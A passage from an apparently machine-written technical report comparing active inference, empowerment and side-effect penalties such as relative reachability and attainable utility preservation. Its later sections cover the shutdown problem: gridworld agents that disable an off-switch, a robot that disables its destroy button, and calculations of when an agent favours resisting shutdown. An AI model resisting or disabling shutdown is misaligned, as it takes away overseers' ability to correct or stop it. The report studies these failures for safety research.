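- a summary of the past, such as a current belief, contains everything needed to predict what comes next;
- the total return builds up step by step;
- the way the agent averages over uncertainty is compatible with both.

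Sophisticated inference updates its belief after each observation and adds up its score step by step. A method that fixes all its actions in advance can't let later actions depend on later beliefs, so it isn't guaranteed to satisfy Bellman's principle beyond one step.

### A safe place to be stuck

In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) argue that planning over beliefs helps because later actions can depend on later observations, and that this benefit doesn't require searching a tree. They tested this in a maze whose absorbing state is safe, which makes it a useful check on whether such an agent can resist committing to an easy option.

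The maze has five locations in a ring, and the goal is at one of two possible locations. The agent can choose how reliable its movements are. At the highest setting they always work, but at lower settings they may drop the agent into the absorbing state. Ending there gives a reward of 0.33. At the highest setting, ending at the goal gives a reward of 1, and ending anywhere else on the ring gives −1. A cue reveals which location is the goal, but the agent then resumes from a random location on the ring.

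An agent that must fix its moves in advance can't use the cue. Wherever those moves take it, the random restart leaves it with a one-in-five chance of being at the goal, for an average payoff of −0.6. If it skips the cue and guesses, it averages zero at best. The absorbing state is therefore its best choice. An agent that can adapt its moves to where it lands and what it has learned can expect a payoff of 1, so it has good reason to avoid the absorbing state.

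Nuijten and de Vries found that agents needed both a drive to seek information and the ability to let later actions depend on later states. Agents without the drive didn't look for information, even when they could have adapted to what they learned. An agent with the drive but not the ability failed to reach the goal reliably. Sophisticated inference solved the maze, and so did a method that had both but used no explicit tree search. In both cases, the agent avoided the safe, absorbing state because it expected something better outside. If that state had offered more reward than the goal, the same reasoning would have led the agent to enter it.

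### How much should an agent pay to look?

Engineers often give an agent a reward for reducing its uncertainty, known as a belief-dependent utility, and adjust its weight by hand for each task. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) study problems in which an agent can make observations, usually with a penalty, before one final choice. They prove that minimising expected free energy recursively in these problems is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, where information gain has a weight of exactly 1 if both are measured in nats.

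The information-gain bonus can make up for a short horizon. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead may miss the reward that an observation would eventually lead to, but it can still count the information gained. On a large grid called Tileworld, the bonus raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. This helps with irreversible choices because the bonus rewards a short-horizon agent for gathering information before it commits.

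Cooper and Velasquez also derive what a single observation is worth when there are two equally likely possibilities. If the observation makes the agent right with probability p, instead of one half, it adds

(p − ½) × (reward for being right − payoff for being wrong)

In the maze, the agent's chance of a reward rises from 50% to 90%, and the payoffs are 2 and −2, so the formula gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 nats, the same as before. An agent that valued only reward would give up as much as 1.6 nats for the cue, and the active inference agent as much as 1.78.

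In that narrow range, the active inference agent loses more by getting the cue than it gains in reward. Cooper and Velasquez found similar over-exploration in a test where the penalty for a wrong choice equalled the reward for a right one. The best weight there was 0.5, and an agent with a weight of 1 gathered too much information. When the penalty was five or ten times the reward, their formula showed that an observation would be worth making without any bonus. Curiosity therefore adds the least when a wrong commitment would do the most damage, at least for an agent that plans far enough ahead to foresee that damage. Curiosity also can't add delay indefinitely, because an agent can learn only so much about a fixed unknown.

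### Losses the planner never counts

Planning over beliefs protects an agent from a bad commitment only if the plan includes the consequences, and a planner with a short horizon leaves most of them out. For example, suppose a trap gives an agent 3 nats of benefit on the first move and then takes away 1 nat on every later move. A planner that looks three moves ahead calculates a net gain of 1 nat and enters the trap, although it would have a net loss of 96 nats over 100 moves. Looking five moves ahead is enough to avoid the trap, because the plan then shows a net loss of 1 nat.

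Planning over a longer horizon takes a lot of computation. In *Branching Time Active Inference*, Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) propose building the search tree a branch at a time and exploring only the branches that seem worthwhile. One of their two versions passes expected free energy back towards the present, as sophisticated inference does. Building only part of the tree saves a great deal of memory, but the agent can miss a permanent loss on a branch that the search hasn't reached.

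Pruning can make the planner underestimate a loss even when the loss falls well within the horizon. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of putting the agent in an absorbing state where it loses 10 nats per move for 20 moves, and otherwise causes no loss. The expected loss is 5% of 200, or 10 nats. But 5% is below the threshold of 1/16, so the planner counts the first move in the absorbing state and then drops the branch. It therefore calculates an expected loss of only 0.5 nats, and would accept the risk for any benefit larger than that.

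The error is worse when the risk recurs. An agent that runs a 5% risk at each of those 20 moves has a 64% chance of reaching the absorbing state, and its expected loss is about 78 nats. Because each risk is below the threshold when the planner evaluates it, the planner counts at most 10 of them.

Pruning unlikely actions can also remove escape routes from the search. If the planner judges two available actions by their immediate scores, it drops the worse one when the scores differ by more than 2.7 nats. The agent would then never consider a way out of danger whose first step scores that badly, however good the situation it leads to.

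A designer can correct some of these errors with little computation. The terminal-cost formula counts the full loss from an absorbing state on entry, so the planner doesn't have to follow the branch. In the example with a single 5% risk, counting all 200 nats on entry restores the correct expected loss of 10 nats. This works only for states that the model already identifies as absorbing. In an absorbing region, the loss depends on what the agent does after it enters, so the planner still has to look ahead.

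## Do the two objectives prevent irreversible side effects?

An agent can avoid every absorbing state and still do permanent damage. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can still move around as freely as before, but nobody can use the vase again. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the agent's goal didn't require. Some irreversible changes are not side effects, because the goal requires them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast breaking the vase with breaking eggs, which an agent must do to make an omelette.

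Neither empowerment nor expected free energy reliably prevents irreversible side effects. Breaking a vase, for example, may not change the number of options the agent keeps or affect the outcomes it prefers. Separate penalties for side effects work better, at least in small simulated worlds.

### Penalties for lost options

The simplest penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return to its starting state, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to one side. Both actions prevent a return to the starting state, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the side, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. When Krakovna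 and colleagues gave an agent this penalty, it took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to reach. The reachability of a state x from a state s, written R(s; x), is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. If the best route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. Without discounting, every state that the agent can be sure of reaching eventually scores 1. The penalty is

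d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline for comparison, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. The agent maximises its task reward minus β × d, where the designer sets the weight β. Ideally, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

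Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the agent's task. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R is now the task reward, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a fraction of the auxiliary reward the agent could have collected by waiting.

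The designer doesn't need to include the right goal in the auxiliary set. Turner and colleagues reason that damage usually affects many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably remain able to pursue the goal its designer should have given it.

Their formula penalises gains as well as losses, mainly because an agent penalised only for losses could disable its off-switch without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

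### The baseline

The baseline matters as much as the formula. One option is the starting state, which works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents with this baseline and either of the two penalties therefore took the dish off the belt. Preventing a change that the agent did not cause is called interference.

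The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent deviated from the baseline for as long as the vase stayed intact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

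Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by undoing the action later. To count delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. Otherwise, it could drop a vase from a tall building without penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later and its fall is by then part of the baseline.

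Doing nothing can cause harm, as when an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering and crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that if inaction is the baseline, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring the agent's impact, not a standard of good performance. Researchers still use baselines. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises an action for the harm it risks compared with a reference action.

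### A one-way door

An example can show how the measures differ. Suppose an agent is in a room of 8 states, and a one-way door leads to a room of 16. In one step, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in the same room. It can go through the door only from one state in the small room, the doorway, and it always arrives at the same state in the large room. Its moves never fail. Going through the door is irreversible, so the agent can never return to any of the 8 states in the small room.

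| Measure | In the small room | In the large room | Result of going through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over three steps | 4.58 bits | 4 bits | Falls by 0.58 bits |
| Empowerment over one step | 3 bits | 4 bits | Rises by 1 bit |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 24 states in reach | 16 states in reach | Penalty of 8/24 |
| Attainable utility, goal in the small room | 99 | 0 | Penalty of 1.00 |
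| Attainable utility, goal in the large room | 98 | 99 | Penalty of 0.01 |
| Expected free energy, flat preferences | 3.18 nats per step | 3.18 nats per step | No change |

Over three steps, the agent in the small room can reach any of the 24 states, so empowerment gives it a reason to stay. Over one step, an agent away from the doorway can't reach the other room, so its empowerment is lower than it would be in the larger room. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment goes to the doorway, where the far side counts as a ninth end state, and then goes through. Adding up one-step empowerment over time doesn't prevent this, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the total is 400 bits in the large room and at most 317 in the small one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, criticises empowerment for depending so heavily on an arbitrary choice of horizon.

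The attainable utility figures are for an agent at the doorway, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an auxiliary goal that gives one unit of reward for each step spent in a particular state. Going through the doorway makes a goal in the small room impossible and a goal in the large room slightly easier, and both count as changes. With one such goal for each of the 24 states, the penalty is 0.34, close to the relative reachability penalty.

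If each auxiliary goal instead gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, the penalty is only about 0.02. An agent pursuing such a goal needs just one good state to settle in, and the best of 16 random states is usually almost as good as the best of 24. So whether attainable utility preservation treats the door as a serious or trivial loss depends on the auxiliary goals.

As before, the loss doesn't change expected free energy if preferences are flat. Losing a state that the agent strongly prefers may not change it either. Suppose the agent has a preference of 0.30 for one state in the large room and 0.29 for one in the small room. In a predictable world, it does best to go to the first and stay there. It would never have gone back for the second, so losing the second doesn't raise its expected free energy. An irreversible loss raises expected free energy only if it leaves the agent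 with worse outcomes than it would otherwise have had.

One advantage of this indifference is that an active inference agent with no preference about sushi has no reason to take it from the customer. An empowerment agent that can move the dish may take it to keep it available. Krakovna and colleagues say that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but also encourage interference.

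### Which options, and whose

A designer might try to remove the incentive to interfere by penalising the agent only when its empowerment falls below that of a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that this penalty can miss a loss, because empowerment stays the same if the agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. In their example, an agent takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase breaks at the end of the belt, but the agent now has the sushi, so its empowerment may not have changed. Relative reachability would penalise the loss of every state with an intact vase, whatever the agent gained in exchange.

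Empowerment is also a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses having an agent minimise its empowerment, so that it would avoid positions from which it could easily cause side effects. The paper then notes that a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A dial with 1,000 settings, each making a single lamp flicker slightly differently, would give it nearly 10 bits. Leike and colleagues suggest minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment.

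Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation identify only which of its own options an agent has lost. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical because they depend on what the particular agent can do. A powerful agent could change the world drastically while keeping its own ability to reach other states. An agent that must not increase its own abilities could create a second agent, or persuade a person, to act for it.

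Damage far from the agent may not affect the objectives either. In a comment on a 2020 blog post, Turner gave the example of vases on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's calculation of what it could achieve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that reachability measures also miss cases in which a person can still reach the same states but no longer has any influence over which one they end up in.

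### Four tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on small grids. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and in most tests it earned one point for reaching a goal. If it caused the side effect, it lost two points in a score that it could not see. Four of the tests were:

- **Options:** the agent must not push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal.
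- **Damage:** it must not bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Offset:** after rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it must not put the vase back.
- **Interference:** it must not block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The auxiliary set consisted of 30 randomly generated reward functions, none of which described the side effects. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The table shows which tests each agent passed.

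| Agent | Options | Damage | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, but learning without a model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, but with the starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Same, but with the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
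| Same, but penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agent without a penalty took the shortest route, either going through the person or pushing the crate ahead of it. The agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet because its arrival would have changed what the agent could achieve. Both agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The relative reachability agent did this because saving the vase had made the states with a broken vase harder to reach. Without discounting, it would have had no reason to put the vase back, because it could still have reached those states eventually.

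Relative reachability therefore failed because of its baseline and discounting, not because it counted lost states. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures passed the sushi, vase and box tests with the stepwise baseline. The version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only decreases passed all four tests in the table but failed a fifth, Correction, which involved an off-switch.

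Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. This supports Turner and colleagues' claim that damage affects many goals at once. However, the grid has only one crate, and a large share of its states differ in where that crate is.

The penalty's weight, λ, is harder to choose. In Options, side effects appeared when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary goal to zero value. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, which was more than the one point the agent would earn. A designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel warn that this assumes some range of λ makes the agent both safe and effective, and that the designer would notice when λ left that range.

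### Larger worlds

These grids had at most dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. They thought that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Calculating reachability between every pair of states soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows, because a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs.

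*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned to maximise this reward, and finally learned its real task with a penalty for changing how well it could maximise the auxiliary reward. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed patterns of green cells that were unrelated to its task.

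The results varied a good deal between tasks. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Removing red cells | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

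A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more than attainable utility preservation did in two of the three tasks where only the agent changed the world. In the last task, where the world also changed on its own, an agent with the cruder penalty usually wandered about and earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation is therefore most useful where the world changes on its own, which is also where real agents would work.

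Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well. On the small grids, more goals had meant fewer side effects, so the results with four and eight goals surprised them. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so the damage can be detected with almost any single goal. If so, damage that doesn't affect the chosen goal could still go undetected. The results also remained sensitive to the weight, and at high values the agent stopped moving altogether.

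### Possible future tasks

The penalties described so far were partly ad hoc. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

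In their method, a possible future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to do these tasks quickly. On its own, this reward encourages interference, since an agent that saves the sushi can do more tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. Both set off for the target, and the task counts as complete only when both have arrived. If the agent would need N steps and the imaginary one N′, the value of the task is

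γ^max(N, N′)

The agent gains nothing by being faster than the imaginary one, so making a task easier than it would have been earns it no extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world, doing nothing always maximises this extra reward, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. They also showed that their method gives the agent the same incentives there as relative reachability.

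They went back to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start because the stepwise baseline can leave the agent with no reason to prevent delayed effects of its actions. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Under the older baseline, the vase stays intact by default, so the agent closes the door to avoid the penalty.

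The older baseline also brings back offsetting. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), argues in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that offsetting is often desirable, since closing the door is an example of it. She would handle harmful offsetting through the task reward. If the agent earns reward for every step that the vase stays off the belt, and not just for taking it off, it has a reason not to put it back.

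In tests, an exact version of the future-tasks method caused no side effects and no interference on every grid small enough for it to run. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state avoided the vase, but it pushed boxes into irrecoverable positions whenever its task required some other irreversible action. The exact version ran out of memory on the largest grid, which had three boxes and three coins. On that grid, an approximate neural-network version averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the method. The proof does not cover environments with random events.

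### Calibrated conservatism

None of these methods tells a designer how large the penalty should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. They keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score:

Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

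Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is how useful it rates the action. After each step it observes a loss, ℓ, between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designer chooses the target loss rate, α, and the step size, η. A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below it makes the agent less so. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over T steps is at most

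α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. With a target of 5%, a starting weight of 0, a λ̄ of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the bound is 26% after 100 steps, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces. When weaker language models oversaw stronger ones on programming tasks and in text-based games, a target of 10% produced actual rates of 9.7% and 10.9%.

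The guarantee assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, which rules out cases like the winding road. It also covers only the long-run rate of loss, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This limit is more serious for irreversible outcomes, because the agent becomes more cautious only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is an absorbing state. Loss is also capped at 1 per step, so burning down a house adds no more to the average than the least damage that has a loss of 1. The method is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate side effects than to rare, permanent ones.

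### A side-effect penalty as a preference

Active inference has no separate penalty term, because the agent's prior preferences specify everything it is supposed to seek or avoid. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the assumptions of active inference can in theory be rewritten in its terms. Kuhn's *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) disputes the related claim that active inference includes expected utility theory, and gives several counterexamples. A side-effect penalty can be written as a preference, but this takes more than changing the notation.

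The basic step is to subtract the penalty from each state's utility before converting the utilities to preferences. With a weight of 9, the one-way door's relative reachability penalty of 8/24 becomes a 3-nat gap between each state in the small room and each state in the large one.

This works directly if the baseline is the starting state, because that baseline never changes. For the other baselines, the agent's state has to include extra information. Vika points out that the inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed, which the current state may not reveal. The model can track a second copy of the world in which the agent has never acted, and apply the preferences to pairs of states. For the two rooms, this means 576 pairs instead of 24 states. If chance affects the world, the same chance events have to happen in both copies. Otherwise, if wind broke a vase in only one copy,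 the agent would appear to have caused the difference. The stepwise baseline needs less extra information, since the state only has to record what would have followed from doing nothing on the last step.

The baseline also changes the size of the penalty. With the starting state as baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 3 nats for every step it spends in the large room, or 300 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. With the stepwise baseline, it receives the 3-nat penalty once, when it goes through the door.

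A more serious problem is that active inference rewards varied outcomes. Suppose a vase can break into any of 20 equally likely arrangements of pieces, and the penalty makes each arrangement 3 nats worse than an intact vase. An ordinary reward maximiser would lose 3 nats by breaking the vase. For an active inference agent, the entropy of the 20 arrangements is worth ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which cancels the penalty almost exactly. The designer could prevent this by dividing a fixed preference among all the arrangements, but would then have to decide in advance which states count as the same damage, which general penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. Adding the penalty to expected free energy as a separate term would also work, but the penalty would then no longer be a preference.

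Finally, the agent never observes the world in which it did nothing, so the preferences have to be defined over hidden states instead of observations. The two forms of expected free energy can then give different best plans.

Nobody appears to have added relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or a comparable penalty to an active inference agent. Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no examples. Researchers in the field have only recently begun to compare much simpler preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write that how to specify preferences has received "hardly any attention". They compare four ways of doing so, using hard or soft goals, with or without intermediate goals.

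## Shutdown, finished tasks and other people's options

Sometimes an agent should enter an absorbing state. An operator may want to switch a robot off permanently, and many jobs end with a change the robot can't undo. Permanent shutdown leaves the robot with zero empowerment, and so does finishing a job if that also ends the robot's activity. A robot that seeks its own empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid both.

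Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot with a safety device that shut it down near people. Its empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance, which gave it a reason to stay away from people. They also describe a computer game in which a companion character avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions, including shooting it, as equally likely. The companion was less inclined to flee once its model assumed the player would never kill it. That assumption wouldn't help with an off-switch, because an operator needs the robot to cooperate even when it correctly expects to be switched off.

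### Neither resisting nor seeking shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem by three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and it works effectively until it is shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent may be right to encourage shutdown if continuing to operate would lead to catastrophe.

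An active inference agent can accept being off, because its designer chooses how strongly it prefers that state. But the expected free energy of being off has to match that of running very closely. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose running adds 2.0 nats of expected free energy per step and being off adds 2.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the terminal-cost formula multiplies each figure by 100, so being off forever is 10 nats worse than running forever. At a precision of 1, the agent favours resisting shutdown over allowing it by odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the two figures were swapped, the agent would favour seeking shutdown by the same odds.

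A designer could easily make a mismatch of 0.1 nats, since it means giving one outcome a preference only 10.5% higher than the other. To keep the odds within two to one either way, the designer would have to keep the mismatch below 0.007 nats per step. The penalty for running also changes as the agent works. A robot about to reach a preferred state expects lower penalties than one that has just set out, so no single preference for the off state can balance the penalties in both cases.

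A designer could penalise interference instead. Suppose the agent's state records whether it has tampered with the switch, and each step with tampering on record adds a penalty of 0.5 nats. Over 100 steps the total is 50 nats, which outweighs a mismatch of 10. The record also has to distinguish an agent that the operator turned off from one that turned itself off. The penalty covers only the kinds of interference the designer has thought of, and an agent might still talk the operator out of using the switch.

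*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt by proving that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across a whole class of decision problems. It models shutdown as an absorbing state with zero reward. This matters for active inference because minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising a reward in some settings. The result doesn't rule out a good balance in one well-understood environment. The paper's remedy is to rank several reward functions, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions.

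Another approach is to make the agent unsure whether it should carry on. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. For example, suppose the agent believes that carrying on is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and that the person will switch the agent off only in the second case. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 5 on average, and disabling it is worth 0.

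This protection weakens as the agent becomes more confident that carrying on is good. If it is 90% sure, disabling the switch is worth 8, and leaving the switch alone is worth less if the person decides wrongly more than 10% of the time. The approach also requires an agent that already tries to do what the person wants, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem. The paper's own method modifies an agent's goal, whatever it is, so that the agent accepts shutdown without seeking it.

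### The Correction test

Turner and colleagues tested whether side-effect penalties stop an agent from disabling its off-switch in a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a point for reaching its goal, but shutdown ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. It can't reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and earn nothing.

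| Agent | Left the switch alone |
|---|---|
| No penalty | No |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes |
| Same, but with the inaction baseline | Yes |
| Same, but with the starting state as baseline | No |
| Same, but learning without a model | No |
| Same, but penalising only decreases | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No |

Relative reachability and the decrease-only version failed because resisting shutdown takes no options away from the agent. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be shut down and unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, whereas disabling the switch lets it still pursue all of them, so a penalty on decreases alone is zero. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, so it also penalises this increase. For the same reason, it discourages an agent from turning itself off when people would have left it on.

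The model-free agent failed because shutdown came after a delay. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. If it disables the switch immediately, it can expect 250 points. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty is based on a difference of one point, although shutdown would take away all 250. Turner and colleagues blame the same delay for the starting-state version's failure. The two agents that passed used a model to simulate doing nothing until after shutdown.

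The model-free and starting-state agents left the switch alone when the penalty's weight was above 1. But at those weights, as in the Options test, an agent never finishes a task that ends the episode. Simulating the delay avoided this conflict, and the agent with the stepwise baseline passed at a weight of 0.67.

The test also made shutdown the result of doing nothing. If a robot had to walk to a docking station to be turned off, doing nothing would keep it on, and the same penalty would discourage it from walking there.

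### Measuring people's options

A designer could instead have a robot protect people's options. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocked a person's path, and the person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam. They also measured how much the person's actions could affect what the robot observed. This influence was higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it. A robot that maximised this influence would stay where the person could shut it down.

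A person's empowerment depends on what the robot does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, published in November 2026, makes this explicit by averaging over the robot's actions:

P(s′ given s, a) = sum over b of π(b given s) × P(s′ given s, a, b)

Here a is the person's action, b is the robot's, and π is the robot's policy. Human empowerment is the channel capacity under these averaged probabilities. If a person can ask a robot for any of four drinks and the robot brings the one requested, the person has 2 bits of empowerment over the drink. If the robot always brings tea, or picks a drink at random, the person has none.

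Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prefer to measure the goals a person could attain. They define individual power as

I = log₂ of the sum over g of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With that value, a person who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the person has zero bits, the same as someone with only one goal, which they are sure of reaching.

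A robot that protects people's power can still resist shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and find that it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive the person of its help, while being paused would do so only for a while. The robot may disable the pause button too if the person is very likely to use either button or relies heavily on its help. The robot places no value on its own survival, but it has more reason to stay on when it is more useful.

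### Goal revelation

*Goal Revelation* compares empowerment and individual power with a third measure, goal revelation, which is how much information, in bits, the course of events gives about which goal the person is pursuing. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. They also prove that high individual power guarantees some goal revelation, provided that the candidate goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, however, and goal revelation doesn't guarantee high individual power.

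In the first worked case, a person has three steps and four possible goals. The robot can either let the person operate a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or freeze the board and let the person reach the goals.

| Robot's policy | Human empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Goals reachable, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

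A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, even though the person has no use for it. Adding switches would make the difference even larger.

Goal revelation fails in their second case. An interface gives a person whichever of two outcomes they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each choice can only produce the other outcome, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because the outcome identifies the goal. Individual power drops, as it should, because it depends on whether the person attains the goal.

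The measures also disagreed in simulations that included neither defect. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 58% of the time. A robot choosing states for the person would therefore often choose differently depending on which measure it used.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective. For example, individual power depends on which goals are on the list, and a robot maximising it could manipulate that list. They suggest using records of real interactions to monitor how much power people keep. If people attained the goal they were pursuing 80% of the time, and would have attained it 25% of the time by chance, goal revelation would be at least 0.96 bits. They advise against training a system on this figure because that would create an incentive to corrupt it.

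### Assistants that empower their users

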